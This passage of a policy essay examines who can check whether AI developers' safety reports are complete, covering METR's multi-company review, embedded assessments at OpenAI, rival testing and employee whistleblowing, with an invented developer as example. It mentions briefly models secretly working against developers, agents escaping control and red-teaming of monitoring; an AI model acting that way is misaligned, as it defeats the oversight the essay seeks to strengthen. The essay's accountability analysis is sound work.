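Some of the lost testing would have had little value. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) concludes that voluntary disclosure gives sellers too much incentive to look for information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. Larkfield ran the same coding test eight times to find the highest score, and nobody learned anything useful. *Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure* (Schweizer, 2017) finds that a duty to disclose increases the incentive to look for information when it benefits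 only the other party. Hazard tests come close to that case, since other people would suffer most of the harm. But the model covers two parties negotiating a contract, and Larkfield has no contract with the people a virus would kill.

The rule's main harm would be to discourage exploratory tests outside the minimum set. One of Larkfield's biologists suspects that the model can help with a technique nobody has thought to test, and a lawyer points out that if she checks, the company will have to report what she finds. Sending exploratory results only to the authority, with no penalty for a truthful report, would reduce the lawyer's concern but not remove it, because the authority might still act on the result. A register would help detect this effect. If developers recorded fewer exploratory tests each year while their models grew more capable, the rule would probably be discouraging those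 tests.

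## Who can check that a report is complete?

An officer's signed statement that a report is complete will deter omissions only if somebody might check it. Nobody can check it by reading the report alone. If Larkfield, the invented developer, publishes 12 test results, the report looks the same whether the company ran 12 tests or 40. The checker has to see internal records and start from the right ones.

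Financial auditors have the same problem. To find out whether a company has left sales out of its books, they take delivery notes from the warehouse and look for each sale in the books. They start with the delivery notes because a missing sale won't be in the books. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent is the log of jobs that ran on its computers. Suppose Larkfield ran 40 automated hazard tests and listed only 36. A checker who picks ten tests at random from the computing logs has about a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one of the missing four, and picking 20 raises the chance to about 95 per cent. Picking from Larkfield's own list would never reveal any of them. The virus trial would be harder to trace because the students worked in a laboratory, so the checker might need purchase orders or a conversation with a biologist.

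Outsiders sometimes discover an omission without any access, because a model has affected them. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary written with two co-authors who also support whistleblowers, Koch (2026) complains that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. OpenAI also kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked". But a bad test result usually affects nobody outside the company, so there is no victim to report it.

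### METR's report on four companies

Most outside testing produces new results without showing what other results exist. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside assessments of areas including hacking, deception and the planning of laboratory work. These testers can contradict the company's figures, but they can't tell whether the company ran a similar test a month earlier and got a worse result. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

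METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026, relied on much more access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw written reasoning. Each also supplied unpublished information about the models' abilities, how it used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. Because METR assessed companies instead of individual releases, a developer couldn't keep a model out of the review just by not releasing it.

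METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which parts of its unpublished information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before the planned publication date, but they had no right to approve it. METR made minor edits after their comments. Some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit reports to the company for approval.

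According to the redaction statement at the top of the public report, the companies removed nothing else "that was important to our conclusions", except where the report notes otherwise. If they had, METR would have published a qualified statement or a note in the text. Readers therefore learn that the evidence they can't see would not have overturned the conclusions.

But the statement covers only information that METR saw and a company then removed. If Larkfield never mentioned its virus trial to METR, METR could honestly state that nothing important had been removed. METR also judged importance by whether the information affected its conclusions, which concerned AI agents escaping their developers' control. A company could remove an alarming biology result without affecting those conclusions. METR acknowledges that deciding what mattered was subjective, and that companies removed some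 interesting supporting details without any note in the report.

A larger gap is that a company could withdraw from the exercise at any time before it approved the release of any information, and METR would not announce the withdrawal. The company could apparently read its private report first. The public knows that four companies stayed, but can't tell whether a fifth joined, disliked what METR found and left. Dye's explanation for silence applies here too, because a company that left would look the same as one that never took part.

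METR writes that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It objected to redactions only when they were fairly serious, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Any careful editor might drop such a claim, but METR also had to consider whether the company would give it access again. It says that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public.

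### Assessors inside the building

Embedded assessments go further by placing outside researchers within the developer, usually in its offices, with access to its systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) identifies two early examples. In the first, METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring. In the second, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. The researchers couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

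Charnock and colleagues set out four options for what the public learns from such an assessment: nothing, a statement that it took place, a summary report or a detailed report. A bare statement may be worse than nothing, since the company gets credit for inviting the assessors whatever they found. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least quarterly, covering the evidence, the limitations and any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. The developer would have a narrow right to remove sensitive information, while the assessor would keep editorial control and say whether the removals matter to the conclusions.

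They also recommend that the developer grant every request for further information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it must share with the assessor. This recommendation would do the most for completeness. An assessor could ask for the computing logs and draw its own sample of tests from them. If the developer refused, the assessor would at least know that it had.

On 12 September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before the assessor publishes them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced a pilot with four organisations:

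- Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

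None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI has published all its capability assessments. The pilot covers how models behave and whether safeguards work, so it does not cover a biology result missing from a system card. Transluce comes closest, because it will judge the scope and quality of OpenAI's tests, but it will see only a selection of them. METR can sample records and set its own priorities, but only within one training run.

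Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. That method could also test completeness if the developer claimed that its report was complete. For example, if an officer signed a statement that Larkfield had reported every hazard result, a single unreported result would disprove it. Without that statement, an assessor working through Larkfield's list of claims might never look for the virus trial.

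### What the assessors may publish

Apollo plans two public reports, one on what training rewards and the other on testing, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect misbehaviour. Both will list the questions that Apollo could not assess. Under Apollo's publication terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can request the removal of confidential evidence, but not of a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal. It can also explain how refusals and removals limit its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe its conditions and limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

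Suppose Larkfield accepted the same terms and a biologist told the assessor about the virus trial in conversation. The assessor couldn't publish her account. If Larkfield declined to confirm it, the assessor could report the refusal, but readers might not learn what Larkfield had declined to confirm. If the assessor found the trial in Larkfield's files, it could publish the finding, subject to redaction. So conversations mainly help the assessor know where to look, and they lose most of their value if the assessor can't then open the files.

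Transluce accepted tighter restrictions. It will have access to at least one internal-only model, but it can't publish results about such models. OpenAI can also ask it to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could include almost anything an embedded assessor learns. However, the full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce also promises to report what further access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. A list of refusals would show readers what Transluce had been unable to check.

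### Does the pilot keep Altman's promise?

Critics say that the pilot falls well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation, so an employee who knows about a missing result would have good reason not to contact Apollo. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

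The disagreement grew in December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the original terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence a decision while talks continued, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

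Chen's word "initial" suggests that OpenAI may expand the access later, but he doesn't say in the quoted reply how much it intended to give at first. In November, OpenAI announced that it would give Apollo selected models and checkpoints, in the plural, along with monitoring systems and training records. If Meinke's description is right, OpenAI has offered less than it announced. Faisal notes that OpenAI argues against government-led oversight partly on the grounds that outside groups like Apollo can do the job, so the pilot also bears on the company's case against that oversight.

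The case for the pilot is that no law required it and that its credible assessors will see material outsiders almost never see. Mowshowitz welcomes it for these reasons but insists that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. A spokesperson told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Transluce expects a second assessment with broader access in early 2027. It is sensible for a company to start small when it gives outsiders access to its most valuable secrets.

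Altman didn't define "employee-like", and few employees at any company can see everything. Charnock and colleagues reasonably define it as the access given to staff who do similar risk assessments or to senior alignment researchers. Those people can presumably message a colleague without asking permission. By that standard the pilot falls short of the promise, though its assessors can at least say so in public, as Apollo has done.

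### Testing by rivals

A competitor has the expertise to test a frontier model and a motive to find its faults. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that such tests involve so many design choices that no single research team can explore every productive idea.

The two companies later planned another agreement to test each other's models, but abandoned it "for unknown reasons" after reaching the contract stage. This account is third-hand. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, an article for investors, takes it from a summary on The AI Daily Brief, a news programme, and doesn't name the original report. The article doesn't establish which company withdrew, or when.

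Ehsan suggests some possible reasons. A rival that probes a model learns its weaknesses and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. A written warning from a competitor would also be strong evidence in court if the developer released the model anyway and it caused harm. Elon Musk, who had proposed something similar, said the liability in that case "would be enormous". These explanations are plausible, but Ehsan gives no evidence that either company acted for these reasons.

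Even with a successful agreement, readers might not have known whether a report was complete. Anthropic could have discovered that an OpenAI model was better at hacking than its system card suggested. But it would not have seen OpenAI's other results unless the contract also gave it access to the test records, and each company has strong commercial reasons to keep such records from the other. Two companies that test each other may also be lenient, since each knows that the other will test its model in turn.

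### Employees

Employees need no special access, because they run the tests. A biologist who worked on Larkfield's virus trial can see that the system card omits it, but she knows little about what the hacking team has left out. One employee can therefore prove that a report is incomplete, but it would take someone from every team to vouch that nothing is missing.

Employees also risk their jobs. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Days earlier, its president had signed the White House Accord, which includes a commitment to external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

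Korbak had been a point of contact for METR in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Koch and his co-authors object that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators, then reportedly dismissed people for allegedly doing so. The OpenAI statement they quote doesn't say what information the researchers mishandled or who received it.

The other two cases differ. Balesni says he was told the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He had worked with executives and the board on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning comprehensible. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still access because of an IT error at OpenAI, and reported it within minutes. Koch complains that OpenAI repeated its accusation without publishing further evidence.

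Both accounts of the contact with METR could be true, because a company can tell a researcher to help an assessor and still restrict which documents he may share. Neither the messages nor the rules have been published, so the public can't check whether Korbak broke the rules. There is also no public evidence that any of the three revealed a result OpenAI wanted to hide, so the case doesn't show that the company suppressed one. The dismissals could still make other staff more cautious, and a contact who passes on only what managers have approved adds little to the documents the managers would have sent anyway. METR continued to work with OpenAI and joined the November pilot.

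The law would not clearly protect someone in Korbak's position. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report to the attorney general or a federal authority, and METR is neither. A safety researcher who discovers an omission therefore has stronger protection if she reports it to either authority than if she tells an assessor at METR, who may be better able to understand it.

### How the checkers compare

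The table compares the checkers by the terms they have accepted. For a rival and an employee, it uses the position they would usually be in.

| Checker | Access | Independence and funding | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, *Frontier Risk Report* | Strongest internal models, and information that the companies supplied | Needs the companies' cooperation for the next report | Writes the report, but companies can remove their unpublished information |
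| Apollo, at OpenAI | Selected models and records; approved staff; scope in dispute | Has done joint research with OpenAI | Can describe its limits; can't rely on employees' word alone |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Selected tests and transcripts; at least one internal-only model | Takes no pay; OpenAI provides computing and approves the staff | Nothing about internal-only models; full version goes to a board committee |
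| Rival developer | The model, but probably not the test records | Has its own money, and competes for the same customers | Depends on the contract |
| Employee | Own team's records, and some of other teams' | Developer pays the salary | Legal protection mainly for reports to officials |

Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, but he also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a possible OpenAI takeover worth more than $5 billion.

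The outside assessors in the table all need the developer's permission, whereas the law gives inspectors access to banks, nuclear plants and meat producers. AI law is beginning to move in that direction. Charnock and colleagues cite Illinois' SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its rules on safety frameworks. Such an auditor could catch a company that breaks the rules, but would have no clear reason to object to an omission the rules allow.

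Employees and embedded assessors could make up for each other's weaknesses. A biologist on staff can tell an assessor about the missing trial without having to prove anything, and the assessor can find it in the files and publish it without risking a salary. Apollo's terms allow this in principle, because Apollo may publish whatever it can establish independently. But the assessor would need access to the complete test logs instead of a selection, and any employee would need a confidential way to contact the assessor, neither of which OpenAI's pilot provides.
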